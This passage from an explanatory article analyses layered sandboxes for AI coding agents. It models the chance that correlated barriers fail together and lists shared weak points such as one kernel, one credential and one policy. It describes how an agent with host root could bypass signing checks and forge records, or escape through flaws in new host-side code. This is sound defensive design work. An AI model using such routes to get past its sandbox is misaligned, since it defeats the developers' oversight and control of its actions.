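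*Tracekit Box* gives the agent a copy of the project folder. When the agent finishes, its changes come back as a patch, and a separate signing program must approve each file before anything reaches the original folder. Sensitive files need a person's explicit consent. This makes it harder for an agent to slip a harmful script past the developer, if the developer reads the changes.

The signing program runs on the same host as the rest of the system, and the current version runs Firecracker without its jailer. An agent that gained root on the host could therefore bypass the checks and sign false records. Airlock's outside ledger avoids part of that problem by keeping earlier records on somebody else's machines.

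### When two layers share a weakness

All these designs put one barrier behind another. If two barriers each fail 5 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.25 percent of the time (0.05²). Real barriers usually have something in common. A standard model from reliability engineering handles this by splitting each barrier's risk, p, into a shared part and a separate part. If b is the shared fraction, the chance that both barriers fail is approximately

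P = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term is the chance of one event that defeats both barriers. The second is the chance that each fails for a reason of its own. With p = 5 percent and b = 10 percent,

P = 0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² = 0.005 + 0.002025 ≈ 0.70 percent

This is almost three times the figure for independent barriers, and most of it comes from the shared cause. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. All its figures are illustrative because nobody has measured p or b for an agent sandbox.

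| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| One barrier | 5% |
| Two barriers, nothing shared | 0.25% |
| Two barriers, 10% shared | 0.70% |
| Three barriers, 10% shared by all | 0.51% |
| Two barriers, 5% shared | 0.48% |
| Two barriers, 50% shared | 2.56% |

Adding a third barrier reduces the risk slightly less than halving the failures that the first two share. With b at 10 percent, adding more barriers can never bring the risk below 0.5 percent, because the shared event defeats them all.

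Shared causes are easy to find in the systems described so far:

- **One kernel.** Two nested containers on a host both depend on its kernel. Airlock's two VMs have separate kernels, but both run the same version of Linux.
- **One credential.** Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one for the package proxy.
- **One administrator.** In the simplest configuration of *Tracekit Box*, the signing program runs under the same user account as the rest of the system, so whoever controls that account can reach the signing key.
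- **One policy.** Airlock restricts files once inside the agent's VM and again in the Airlock VM, but it derives both sets of rules from the same policy. If the operator lists the wrong folder, both layers allow access to it.

The model treats failures as chance events, but an attacker can look for the shared weakness first. For an agent sandbox, b should therefore describe how many of the attacks an agent is likely to try would defeat both barriers. The amount of code the barriers share can overstate or understate this risk. Airlock's two kernels share nearly all their code, but an agent can reach very little of the second one. Two completely different programs may share a password that would let an attacker past both.

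The model also applies only when an attacker must defeat every barrier. If defeating any one barrier is enough, adding barriers raises the risk.

### The objection that every layer is new code

One objection to adding layers is that each one is also new trusted code, often written recently and examined by few people. *Tracekit Box* contains about 25,600 lines of Go code. Its developers used 15 automatic tests that feed malformed data to the parts that read hostile input, and these produced nine findings. They have fixed all nine, but the findings show that a new security layer brings its own mistakes. A mistake in Airlock's firmware changes could affect even more, because every confidential VM on the machine relies on that firmware, including those unrelated to agents.

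A flaw in a new layer matters most when it is enough to break the policy by itself. If q is the chance of such a flaw and P is the chance that an attacker gets through both barriers, the layer reduces the total risk as long as q + P is less than p, the risk with one barrier. With the figures above, q would have to stay below about 4.3 percent. A badly written layer could exceed that, so the objection is a sound warning, but not a reason to reject every added layer.

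The value of q depends partly on where the new code runs. The main program of Tracekit Box runs on the host and reads data from a hostile VM. If a flaw let the agent run code in that program, the agent would be on the host without having to defeat Firecracker or KVM. Go's memory protections make such a flaw less likely. Airlock runs its equivalent code in a separate VM, so an agent that took over that code would gain access to the keys and the network but would still have to attack the host.

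Operators can also keep q low by giving a new layer far less to do than OpenAI's package proxy had.
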